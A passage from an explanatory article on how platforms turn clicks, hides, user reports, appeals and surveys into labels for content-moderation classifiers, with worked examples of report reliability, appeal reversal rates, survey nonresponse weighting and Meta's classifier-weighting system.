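| Hide, dislike | A few percent of users | Items in their own feeds | Boredom, offence, dislike of the author | Viewers did not mind, or did not notice the button |
| Report | Targets, bystanders, opponents | Items that someone saw and objected to | A suspected violation, disagreement, a grudge | No violation, no viewer who objected, or no faith in reporting |
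| Appeal | Authors of removed content | Removals that the operator lets people contest | A wrong removal, or hope of a second chance | The author accepted the removal, gave up or never knew about appeals |

Most items never draw a complaint, so an operator who wants to use complaints as labels has to decide what silence means.

### Why attention can rise with harm

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Perspective API, gives a well-known definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". If readers do leave, an operator could find toxic comments by tracking where people leave discussions.

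The labels behind Perspective don't show whether a comment drove people away, because nobody observed who left. Conversation AI, the research project that created the models, explained that they score a comment by how similar it is to comments that people had called toxic or said would make them leave. Hartmann and colleagues add that annotators could choose the label for rudeness alone, although the public definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave.

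Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how hiding toxic text changes what readers do. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install an extension in their desktop browsers. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. It used a classifier with nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's and hid everything that scored above 0.3. A score of 0.3 roughly means that three in ten annotators would call the text toxic. The extension removed 6.6% of the content and lowered its average toxicity by 73%.

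People with the cleaner feeds spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and 6.8% less on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, but they opened it less often. Facebook served them 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. They also spent 22% more time on a list of 38 other websites, mainly other social media.

On average, toxic text held these readers' attention. Toxicity may still drive some people away. The experiment recruited heavy users, and a person who had already quit Twitter because of abuse would not have seen the ad.

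Six weeks may also be too short to see people leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, along with public and leaked evidence. In one Facebook test, a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to rise. Both tests suggest that people can tire of content they keep clicking on, though neither test concerned abuse.

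Curiosity may explain some of the short-term attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one, but not posts like the profane one. Clicks on the hateful post may therefore have reflected interest in something people would rather not have seen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a similar pattern in 2018, writing that people engage more with content the closer it gets to breaking the rules, even if they later say they dislike it.

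Clicks also over-represent some people. Cunningham and colleagues summarize a workshop, but experiments also support this point. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that people with more extreme views engaged more actively. People's clicks don't always match what they say they want, either. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

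Another problem is that click logs cover only the posts the ranking system showed. Suppose the system scores each post from 0 to 1 for expected engagement and for quality, and shows posts whose scores total at least 1. A post with a quality score of 0.1 then needs an engagement score of at least 0.9 to appear, while a post with a quality score of 0.9 needs only 0.1. Among the posts shown, those with lower quality will tend to have higher engagement, even if the two are unrelated across all posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such data make the relation hard to measure, although the workshop participants still believed it was real and often large. The browser experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose whose toxic content to hide.

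### Clicks as an input to a classifier

An operator that counts a click as a vote for a post assumes that posts that attract attention are also beneficial. A classifier that takes clicks as an input does not need this assumption, because it learns from labelled examples whether more clicks make a violation more or less probable. For example, if posts that annotators marked as violations tend to attract a burst of comments in the first hour, the classifier can learn to give posts with such a burst a higher score.

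Instagram Engineering's *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* describes using engagement data to help detect unwanted content. Instagram's older classifiers scored a photo or video once, at upload, using only the pixels and caption. The newer model runs every time someone opens a page of Explore, where Instagram recommends posts from accounts that the person does not follow. It rescores each candidate post using the content and current engagement with the post and its author. Instagram's engineers call the combination of old and new models extremely effective at reducing unwanted content, but they give no figures.

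The upload classifiers stayed in place for two reasons. Rare violations are so scarce in the newer model's training data that it may overlook them, and if too many bad posts reach the ranking stage, filtering there leaves too little to show. Engagement also arrives only after people have seen a post, so the first viewers of a violent video would see it before their reactions could help protect anyone else.

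A model with many live inputs can also be unstable. The engineers found that a fault in one input could shift all the scores overnight, so they replaced fixed thresholds with percentiles. These shifts don't affect a filter that blocks the highest-scoring 1% of posts, but the filter always blocks 1%, no matter how many posts violate the rules.

### Hides and dislikes

Hiding a post is a clearer sign of displeasure than opening its comments, but few people do it. At most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control of this kind, apart from following accounts. In 2022 Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

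Facebook nevertheless used this sparse feedback, including clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to train a model that predicts whether a user will dislike a post. When the company added the predictions to its ranking, the prevalence of what it called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Facebook is so large that even 0.5% provides plenty of examples, and the model can use the posts people hid to make predictions about similar posts that nobody has hidden.

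People may hide a post because it is hateful or because they are tired of a relative's holiday photos. A prediction that users will hide a post is therefore better suited to moving it down the feed than to deleting it. Facebook made the signal more informative by looking at who objected. Accounts that drew negative reactions from a diverse set of users tended to post low-quality content. If only one party's supporters dislike a page, its politics may be the reason, but that is less likely if the other party's supporters dislike it too.

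The number of hides also depends on the service's design. One platform raised participation in its controls as much as tenfold through changes such as prompts and more visible buttons. An operator that compared hides before and after such a redesign would see what looked like a surge of disapproval, even though the content had not changed.

### Who reports, and why

Reporting a post takes more effort than hiding one and usually involves naming a rule, so a report looks more like a label. In *Listen to What They Say*, Etienne and Çelebi (2023), both at Meta, checked how well reports work as labels. They reviewed 8,975 items that users in France, the UK and the US had reported as false news on Facebook and Instagram in June 2020. Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of them as false.

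Etienne and Çelebi inferred four profiles of users from the items they reported. Some people report suspected false news, as Meta intends. Others want to annoy the author or punish an opinion. Gym selfies and photos of happy couples were among the items reported as false news. A third group reports real violations, such as scams or nudity, under the wrong heading. The fourth group wants moderators to look into a situation, for example when a post accuses someone of assault and calls for public shaming.

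| What the reported item contained | Share of all items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False news, confirmed by fact-checkers | 7% | Accurate report |
| Another claim that could be false | 35% | Sincere report |
| A different violation, a scam or spam | 20% | Wrong heading |
| A doubtful case | 3% | Unclear |
| An obvious joke, an opinion or nothing relevant | 34% | Dislike of the post or its author |

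The researchers add the second and third rows and conclude that confusion, rather than bad faith, explains 55% of the inaccuracy. But 55% is a share of all the items, and the share of items that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false news is 59%. Both figures depend on the generous assumption that if an item contained any claim someone might reasonably dispute, the reporter had objected to that claim. A person who reported such a post out of spite therefore counts as sincere. However, fact-checkers had not reviewed every item, so more than 7% may have been false.

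Even a misfiled report can help if the operator combines it with others. Etienne and Çelebi trained a small classifier on ten kinds of report, such as "spam", "nudity" and "hate speech", but not on the posts themselves. It reached an F1 score of 0.56 at finding disputed claims and 0.63 at finding items that belonged with other moderators. For French Instagram, where spam was the main problem, the score for finding misdirected items was 0.84, although the test set for one country almost certainly had no more than 200 items. Such a classifier could help send posts to the right reviewer, but it could not be used to decide whether to remove them.

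The categories under which users file complaints come from the operator's form. Shim and Jhaver (2024) note in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* that Reddit asks users to choose one of 14 categories, whereas X leads them through several steps. An operator that redesigns its form can therefore change the mix of complaints even if people still object to the same things.

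People who report content may also differ from those who don't. In *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint et al. (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported possibly illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation that passes such complaints to platforms and the police. They compared them with 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population. The reporters were better educated, much further to the left and far more politically active. Half had attended a protest in the past year. They also cared more about protection from harm and less about free speech.

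Only 18% of respondents had reported an attack on themselves, while about 39% had reported content about a group to which they did not belong. When asked why they report content, 35% cited civic duty. A few frequent reporters made a disproportionate share of the complaints, and their political views were more uniform than those of the rest.

These results may not hold for everyone who reports content to a platform. By one estimate, 34% of Germans have done so, but only about 5% have used an outside organisation. People who used one and then answered a voluntary survey are probably unusually committed. Still, many said they had turned to REspect! because platforms ignored their reports. If people like them stopped reporting, a platform's complaint count would fall while the harm stayed the same.

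This matters more now that operators rely on complaints to start a review. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. Under such a policy, abuse in a group whose members all approve of it may never reach a reviewer. Private and encrypted spaces often have no alternative to user reports, and *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) describes these reports as still the main way harm there is discovered.

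Even counting complaints is difficult. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared two official sources on moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025. Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million actions to users' notices of illegal content in a public database, but reported 2,961 in its transparency report.

### How much one report tells an operator

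Bayes' rule shows what a report is worth. It multiplies the odds that a post is a violation by how much likelier violations are to draw a report:

new odds = old odds × P(report | violation) / P(report | harmless).

Suppose that 1% of posts are violations, and that 2% of violations and 0.05% of harmless posts draw a report. A violation is then 40 times as likely to be reported as a harmless post (2 / 0.05), so a report raises the odds of a violation from 1 to 99 to 40 to 99, or a probability of about 29%. If campaigners start reporting posts they dislike, so that 1% of harmless posts draw a report while the rate for violations stays at 2%, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability that a reported post is a violation falls to about 2%.

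| Per 100,000 posts | Before the campaign | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Violations reported | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless posts reported | about 50 | 990 |
| Chance that a reported post is a violation | about 29% | about 2% |

A reviewer who used to find a violation in about every third or fourth reported post now has to read about 50 to find one. If the operator removed reported posts automatically, nearly all the removals during the campaign would be wrong.

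The lack of a report is weak evidence that a post is harmless. In the same figures, 980 of the 1,000 violations draw no report before the campaign. Violations make up 0.98% of unreported posts, barely less than the 1% among all posts. An operator that labelled every unreported post as harmless would train its classifier on the wrong label for 98% of violations.

The ratio also depends on how many people see a post. Twenty reports from a million viewers may be weaker evidence than two from a hundred, because almost any post will offend somebody if enough people see it.

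### Why ten reports can count as one

If two people report the same post independently, the operator can multiply the ratios. With a ratio of 40 for each, the odds become 1,600 to 99, and the probability rises from 29% to about 94%. For two reports in general, however, the second ratio has to take the first report into account:

P(second report | first report, violation) / P(second report | first report, harmless).

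Suppose the second person belongs to a group whose members copy their leader's reports 90% of the time, whether or not the post breaks a rule. The ratio for the second report is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the probability stays at 29%. Reports from a tenth or hundredth member wouldn't change it either. An operator that treated these reports as independent would become almost certain of a violation based on one person's opinion.

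Etienne and Çelebi cite a 2020 investigation by the Stanford Internet Observatory into a network of Pakistan-based accounts that used mass reporting to silence critics. One person can also inflate the number of reports. An Instagram user in Etienne and Çelebi's data filed 2,962 reports about 60 items, or nearly 50 per item. The user was often right to complain, since 10 of the 11 items that the researchers had labelled contained a disputed claim. But repeat reports from the same person add no new information about an item.

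Etienne and Çelebi found that the number of reports on an Instagram post helped separate disputed claims from irrelevant posts. It was much less useful for separating disputed claims from opinions and obvious jokes unless a post had more than about 20,000 reports. They argue that a reporter's credibility would be a better guide, though they did not test this.

Some platforms do calculate a trust score for each user. Cunningham and colleagues describe using such scores to decide whether to demote a post at once or send it to a reviewer first, and to identify people who take part in coordinated campaigns. The platforms do not publish their formulas, but a simple one would be

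trust = (u + 2) / (n + 10),

where n is the number of different items that a user has reported and u is the number of those reports that reviewers upheld. A newcomer starts at 0.20. One success raises the score only to 0.27, because a single report could be luck, while 45 successes out of 50 raise it to 0.78. Counting items rather than reports keeps people from gaining credit by repeating themselves.

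A trust score measures how often reviewers agreed with a user, which can differ from how often the user was right. Somebody who reports a new slur before reviewers recognise it will lose trust, just when the operator most needs to hear about it. A user who is good at spotting spam may be a poor judge of hate speech, so it makes sense to keep separate scores for different rules. People planning an attack can also earn trust first by reporting obvious violations.

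Reports from users with high trust scores are not necessarily independent, since ten trusted members of one group may all be repeating a single judgement. Some platforms limit the damage by capping the influence of such reports. An operator could also count reports from accounts that usually act together as a single report, but this may discount neighbours who all saw the same real threat.

The safest response to a burst of reports is one that does little harm if the reports are false. LinkedIn uses reports to decide what its reviewers should look at first. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, checks that an account's owner is human after several reports against the account. A coordinated campaign can still waste a reviewer's time or annoy an innocent user, but it cannot get a post deleted through the number of reports alone.

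### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Reports mostly concern content that is still up, while appeals concern content the operator has removed. "The share of successful appeals" can refer to two different measures, and neither is equal to the classifier's error rate.

Suppose an operator removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the wrong removals and a tenth of the 900 correct ones, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. The operator reverses 45 of the 50 wrong removals that users appealed and upholds the other 95 appealed removals. It has then reversed 32% of appealed removals and 4.5% of all removals, although 10% of all removals were wrong.

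Then the operator moves the appeal button to a menu where only half as many people find it. The operator still reverses about 32% of appealed removals, but the share of all removals reversed drops to about 2.3%, even though the classifier makes just as many mistakes as before. The operator also can't treat unappealed removals as confirmed violations, since in the original example they included 50 of the 100 harmless posts.

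Appeals can still set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, point out that every genuine reversal is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share of them that are not genuine admissions, then

wrong removals ≥ (1 − ε)R.

Reversals on appeal give a minimum for the number of wrong removals, regardless of who appeals or why. If few people appeal, this minimum will be far below the true number, but it cannot be above it. In the paper's example, a platform that aims for at most 3% wrong removals makes one million removals and reverses 47,000. If every reversal corrected a wrong removal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals did not correct a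 wrong removal.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the removal was a mistake. The platform may have restored the post out of goodwill, because the rule had changed, or because the author supplied new evidence. The reversals must also come from the same set of removals they are divided by. If a platform divides its May reversals by its May removals, some of the reversals will be of posts removed in April, and the result will no longer be a minimum error rate.

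A low number of reversals does not prove that a classifier works well. If authors can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% target, however bad the classifier is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to call such a result uninformative rather than clean. They also warn that a platform can lower the number simply by granting fewer appeals.

EU rules require platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation but do not define how to calculate it. A platform could therefore count every removal it did not reverse as correct, which would raise the reported precision of the operator in the example from 90% to 95.5%. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook reported a precision of 96% for the second half of 2025. How impressive that is depends on whether Facebook had people relabel a random sample of removals or simply counted successful appeals.

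User reports allow a similar calculation for the violations that a classifier misses. If a platform correctly removed T posts and later confirmed that it had missed C others, its recall is at most T / (T + C). With one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. T has to include violating posts that the platform removed by any route, including those removed by other teams, or the calculated maximum will be too low.

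Both calculations use the platform's own interpretation of its policy as the standard. If appeal reviewers misapply a rule in the same way as the classifier, they will reject justified appeals, and the number of reversals will stay low. The records will show those appeals as rejected, and the users whose posts were removed may be the only people who notice the mistake.

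## What short surveys measure and how they train a classifier

Clicks, reports and appeals come from people who chose to act. An item-level survey is a short question about one piece of content that the operator shows to randomly chosen users, so it also reaches people who would have scrolled past without responding. Only a tiny share of views can produce an answer, so the operator trains a model on those answers to predict the rest. The operator then uses the predictions to move posts up or down in people's feeds. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised already used such surveys.

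*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of this process at Meta, from wording a question to running a 14-day experiment on a large video feed. The model predicts whether people will say they want to come back for similar posts. This doesn't measure safety, but an operator would follow the same steps with a question about harm, as TikTok has done.

### Choosing the question

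Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta put three questions to users in 18 countries, each in a separate survey with five possible answers.

| Survey | Question | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user is to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
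| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Answers to these similar questions overlap only partly. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers within a topic and found a correlation of 0.63 between wanting to return and finding a video worth one's time. Squaring this gives 0.40, so each measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. The correlation varied by topic. It was 0.69 for videos on subjects like learning and DIY, and 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion.

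The question about returning helped to predict who would be back the next day. Adding its answers to a model that already used each person's past activity raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference. If two questions this similar can differ so much in what they predict, an operator who wants to know about harm can't assume that a question about satisfaction will measure it.

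Workshop participants had also found that wording changed the results. Asking whether a post made the user angry often gave significantly different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube tried to spread out the favourable answers with a scale that ran from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". This scale helps separate good videos from excellent ones, but an operator looking for harm needs to distinguish between the bad ones.

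### Correcting for who answers

Meta asked people about randomly chosen recommended videos, whether they had watched or skipped them. This avoids the bias of click logs, but people can still ignore the question. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system in which users answered only about 2% of surveys.

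A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. But if an operator surveys 10,000 people about posts they have just seen, and angry people are five times as likely to answer as everyone else, the responses will overrepresent angry people.

| | Angry about the post | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the survey | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance of answering | 10% | 2% |
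| Answers | 100 | 180 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 |
| Weighted answers | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Of the 280 answers, 36% come from angry people, although only 10% of the people surveyed are angry. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this much as Pinterest corrects its prevalence samples, by dividing each answer by the person's chance of giving one. With y = 1 for an angry answer, y = 0 for any other, and p for the chance of answering, the estimate is

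Σ (y / p) / Σ (1 / p),

where the sums cover only the people who answered. In the example this gives 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%, which is the true share.

Pinterest sets the chance of selection itself, but here the operator has to use facts it has about everyone to estimate each person's chance of answering, including for those who didn't answer. It doesn't know which of those people were angry. If it knew only people's ages, and neither anger nor willingness to answer varied with age, every answer would get the same weight and the estimate would stay at 36%.

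Bakhshi and colleagues based their weights on people's age, region, activity and time on the platform. After weighting, the groups were closely balanced on all of these traits. But people of the same age and activity may still differ in how much they liked the video, and balancing on known traits cannot rule this out.

In practice, the bias may be the opposite of the one in the example. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that customers who did not rate a chat service probably had worse experiences than those who did. When satisfied users are more likely to respond, uncorrected surveys make a service look better than it is.

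As with Pinterest's samples, a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate, so Christakopoulou and colleagues capped their weights. In the example, capping the weights at 25 would make the estimate steadier but put it at 1,000 / 5,500, or 18%. In a live test at Google, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying engagement most among people who seldom answer surveys and slightly increased it among the most frequent responders.

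Even a randomised experiment can give a misleading result if the product change affects who answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) analyses this problem. Suppose a redesign makes angry people half as likely to respond but no less angry. The unweighted share of angry answers falls from 36% to 22%, so the redesign appears to have reduced anger.

### From answers to a place in the feed

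To train their model, Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as 1 and the two unlikely answers as 0. They dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. The model computes a weighted sum of facts about the user and the video, including predicted engagement, the topic and earlier negative feedback, and converts it into a probability p that the user would give a favourable answer. The ranking system then adjusts the video's existing score:

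- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed amount, α
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise it leaves the score alone.

Meta did not publish α and β. If they were 0.05 and 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 would gain 0.05, one with p = 0.37 would lose 0.005, and one with p = 0.18 would lose 0.10. Every boosted video gains the same amount, while the demotion grows as p falls.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would get a favourable answer, and the lower threshold so that 60% of demoted videos would get an unfavourable answer. If we ignore neutral answers, about four in ten demoted videos would be ones the person wanted more of. That error rate may be tolerable for demotions, but it would be far too high for removals.

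Bakhshi and colleagues value the survey because its answers share little information with likes, comments and other engagement. But this also makes the answers hard for the model to predict, since many of its inputs are engagement data. The gain in accuracy from 78% to 83% came from people's actual answers, but the ranking system has to use predicted ones.

One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If both follow a bell curve, a post with an above-average prediction has a 56% chance of getting an above-average answer, compared with 50% by chance. Actual answers for the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would still average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. A prediction this weak can help an operator rank millions of posts, but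 a reviewer deciding about one post should give it almost no weight.

### What the experiments measured

During the 14-day experiment, Meta compared users whose feeds included the new adjustment with users whose feeds did not.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
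| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues sometimes call these changes percentage points, but they are almost certainly relative changes, because reports are far too rare to change by that many percentage points.

The researchers describe the lower half of the table as an improvement in content quality and integrity. They also tracked metrics based on integrity classifiers, but none of these appear in their list of significant changes. The evidence consists entirely of users' reactions. Because the model takes earlier negative feedback as an input, it can reduce complaints by showing people less of what they usually complain about, even if the feed contains as many violations as before. A person who enjoys hateful videos may sincerely want to return for more, and the model would then boost those videos for that person.

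Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a figure for violations in a similar project, which used the question about interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and integrity violations fell by 0.34%. Meta does not explain how it counted violations. If the count is sound, optimising for interest reduced low ratings about twenty times as much, in percentage terms, as it reduced violations.

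A 2020 Facebook test had a larger effect on a specific harm, misinformation. For 15 days, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The survey question did not mention truth, so the change presumably worked because people found much of the misinformation worthless. It would do little against false stories that people enjoy. The workshop's participants also warned that a model may predict answers well for cat videos and badly for politics.

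TikTok asks about harm more directly. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. People who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexual, hateful or violent content. The model predicts the probability of each reason, and the ranking system multiplies each probability by its own weight and adds the results to the video's score. After the researchers corrected for who answers, the share of respondents who called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53% in live tests, and the share who complained of sexual content fell by 1.44%.

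These labels are closer to safety, but they are still opinions. "Uninteresting" is one of the listed reasons, so some of the "inappropriate" videos may just have been dull. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random. The correction for nonresponse was far from complete. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, the original model predicted only about a quarter of the complaints they made about sexual content, and the corrected model predicted about half.

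### Choosing a question to justify a demotion

Several platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can use this method to find an "innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its question about whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. According to an internal document from 2020, the question was meant to support models for demoting content.

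Choosing a survey question by which posts it singles out can be reasonable. If careful labels already show which posts are false, a question that singles out the same posts is a better measure than one that doesn't. But this method becomes misleading when the company presents the answers as independent support for its decision. Suppose it already wants to demote a certain kind of political page. It tries twenty questions, keeps the one on which those pages do worst, and announces that users asked for the demotion. Even if the respondents were chosen at random and answered honestly, the evidence is biased because the company picked the question for its result and didn't disclose the other nineteen.

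A company could remove most of this doubt by also publishing the questions it rejected, or by settling on the wording before it sees which posts would be demoted. It could also give its actual reason for the demotion. Critics can't dispute a claim that users didn't find a post worth their time, but if the company says it aims to reduce misinformation, they can challenge how it defines misinformation.

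Facebook did at least separate demotion from rule enforcement in public. In a 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), it announced that it would use surveys, hides and reports to show people less content that they might find inappropriate or not to their taste. Its ban on content that broke the rules did not change.

### Asking about the past week

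Questions about single posts are a poor way to find rare harms. Texas Public Radio (2021) reported Meta's estimate that 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. A survey with 63,708 answers about randomly chosen views would have included only about 35 views of bullying or harassment. An experience survey asks what happened to a person over a period, so each answer covers everything they saw or received in that time.

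Meta's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) asked people on Facebook and Instagram about problems such as nudity, hate speech and bullying. Bejar (2023), a former Facebook engineering director and later an Instagram consultant, released the company's description of the survey in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. TRIPS measured how many people had experienced a problem in the last seven days and how intense the experience was. Meta also let people answer that it had happened more than seven days ago, because they might otherwise have reported older experiences as recent.

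In 2021 Instagram ran a broader survey called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. It asked each respondent about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22, according to slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Of the respondents, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. In an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar gave 51% as the share of users with a "bad or harmful experience". But the list included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so the share who suffered serious harm must have been lower. The share who had experienced any of the 22 issues was probably higher, because nobody was asked about all of them.

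In the same survey, 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 had seen somebody else being bullied in the past week. This seems to contradict Meta's estimate of 5 to 6 views in 10,000, but one figure counts people and the other counts views. If each view has an independent 0.055% chance of showing bullying, the chance that a person sees it at least once in n views is

1 − (1 − 0.00055)^n.

For somebody who sees 700 posts in a week, this is about 32%. Both figures can be right, and the gap between them doesn't prove that Meta's classifiers or labellers missed anything.

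The prevalence estimate's omissions provide better evidence. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) reports that the estimate covered only cases that Meta could judge without further information, such as a report from the victim. Many insults are recognisable only to people who know the history between sender and target. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* also cites BEEF's finding that 60.1% of bullied users said the bullying had happened in direct messages, which a sample of posts from people's feeds would not contain.

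Some harm also falls outside the rules. Bejar's email described how a stranger commented on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars, telling her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her deeply, but Bejar considered it far from a violation. A perfect classifier would leave it up, while an experience survey could still record the harm. Retraining the classifier would not help, so Instagram would have to change the rule or find another remedy, such as the social pressure Bejar recommended.

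Meta has since questioned such surveys. A court filing showed that 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had reported seeing nudity or sexual images they did not want to see. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) quotes testimony in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". According to Shepparton News, a spokesman stressed that the figure came from a survey, not a review of posts. The survey can't establish how many of the images broke a rule, and teenagers may misremember when they saw them. But a review of posts could not have established which images the teenagers had not wanted to see.

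Faulty memory matters less when an operator compares two groups that are equally prone to it. Instagram gave BEEF to both ordinary users and a holdout group without its recent well-being changes. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing images but more likely to worry about their data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which product changes made bullying less severe, by users' own accounts, but no less common, so measuring prevalence alone would have shown no improvement.

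Outsiders can also run experience surveys, because the surveys don't require access to a platform's data. *What on social media is bad for the world?*, published by psychoftech, reports that one in three US adults had recently seen content they considered bad for the world, based on the survey wave that ended in February 2024. People who take such surveys repeatedly may learn that "yes" brings more questions and start answering "no". The article calls this an unlikely explanation for an overall decline in reports over the year, because the decline was concentrated on a few platforms. Instagram's survey reduced the incentive to answer "no" by asking unrelated questions of people who had answered "no" to everything.

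A "yes" in an experience survey can't serve as a training label because it doesn't identify a post, but it can show an operator where to collect labels. In BEEF's follow-up questions, 68.6% of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances said the advances came through direct messages, so labelling more public posts would have done little to help a classifier find them.

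## How feedback changes the weights of classifiers

An operator that runs many classifiers has to decide how much weight to give each one's score. A score of 0.9 from a nudity classifier may mean something very different from a 0.9 from a handwritten rule about scam links, and the difference changes as scammers find ways around the rule. The operator could recalibrate each classifier on a fresh labelled sample, but it would have to repeat this after every change. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki et al., 2022) describes a system at Meta that automatically updated the classifiers' weights every five minutes, based on reviewers' latest decisions.

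### From many scores to one queue

At the end of 2021 Meta had about 15,000 reviewers, who looked at more than two million items a day. Software automatically removed the clearest violations, and reviewers had limited time to check the other suspicious posts. Meta had reserved a fixed amount of that time for each type of violation, which made it hard to respond when one type suddenly became more common. It then switched to Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), a single model that ranked posts across all types. WPIE was more accurate overall, but less precise on particular violations than specialised classifiers, and engineers retrained it only periodically.

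The 2022 system brought back the specialised classifiers, which Avadhanula and colleagues call risk models, and combined their scores. Some risk models were machine-learning models trained on reviewers' past decisions, while others were simple patterns that matched suspicious phrases. Their scores were not comparable, so the system multiplied each score x by a weight β to estimate the severity y that a reviewer would assign. Severity was zero for a harmless post and higher for worse violations.

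Each risk model had several weights, one for each range of its scores. A rule whose low scores are mostly false alarms could therefore have a weight of 0.2 for low scores and 3 for high ones. The system then took the highest result from any risk model:

estimated severity = max (β₁x₁, β₂x₂, …).

Suppose a post scores 0.95 for spam, 0.90 for hate speech and 0.60 for nudity, and the weights for those scores are 0.5, 3.0 and 1.5. Multiplying each score by its weight gives about 0.48, 2.70 and 0.90. The post's estimated severity is the largest of these, the 2.70 for hate speech, although its highest raw score was for spam.

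Taking the maximum keeps several similar risk models from inflating the estimate when their outputs agree. But it also ignores independent evidence, since three unrelated risk models that each give 2.0 produce the same estimate as one. Using a separate weight for each score range can also cause odd jumps at the boundaries. If the weight is 3.00 just below a score of 0.80 and 2.73 at 0.80 and above, a post whose score rises from 0.79 to 0.80 has its weighted score fall from 2.37 to 2.18.

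### What one review does to a weight

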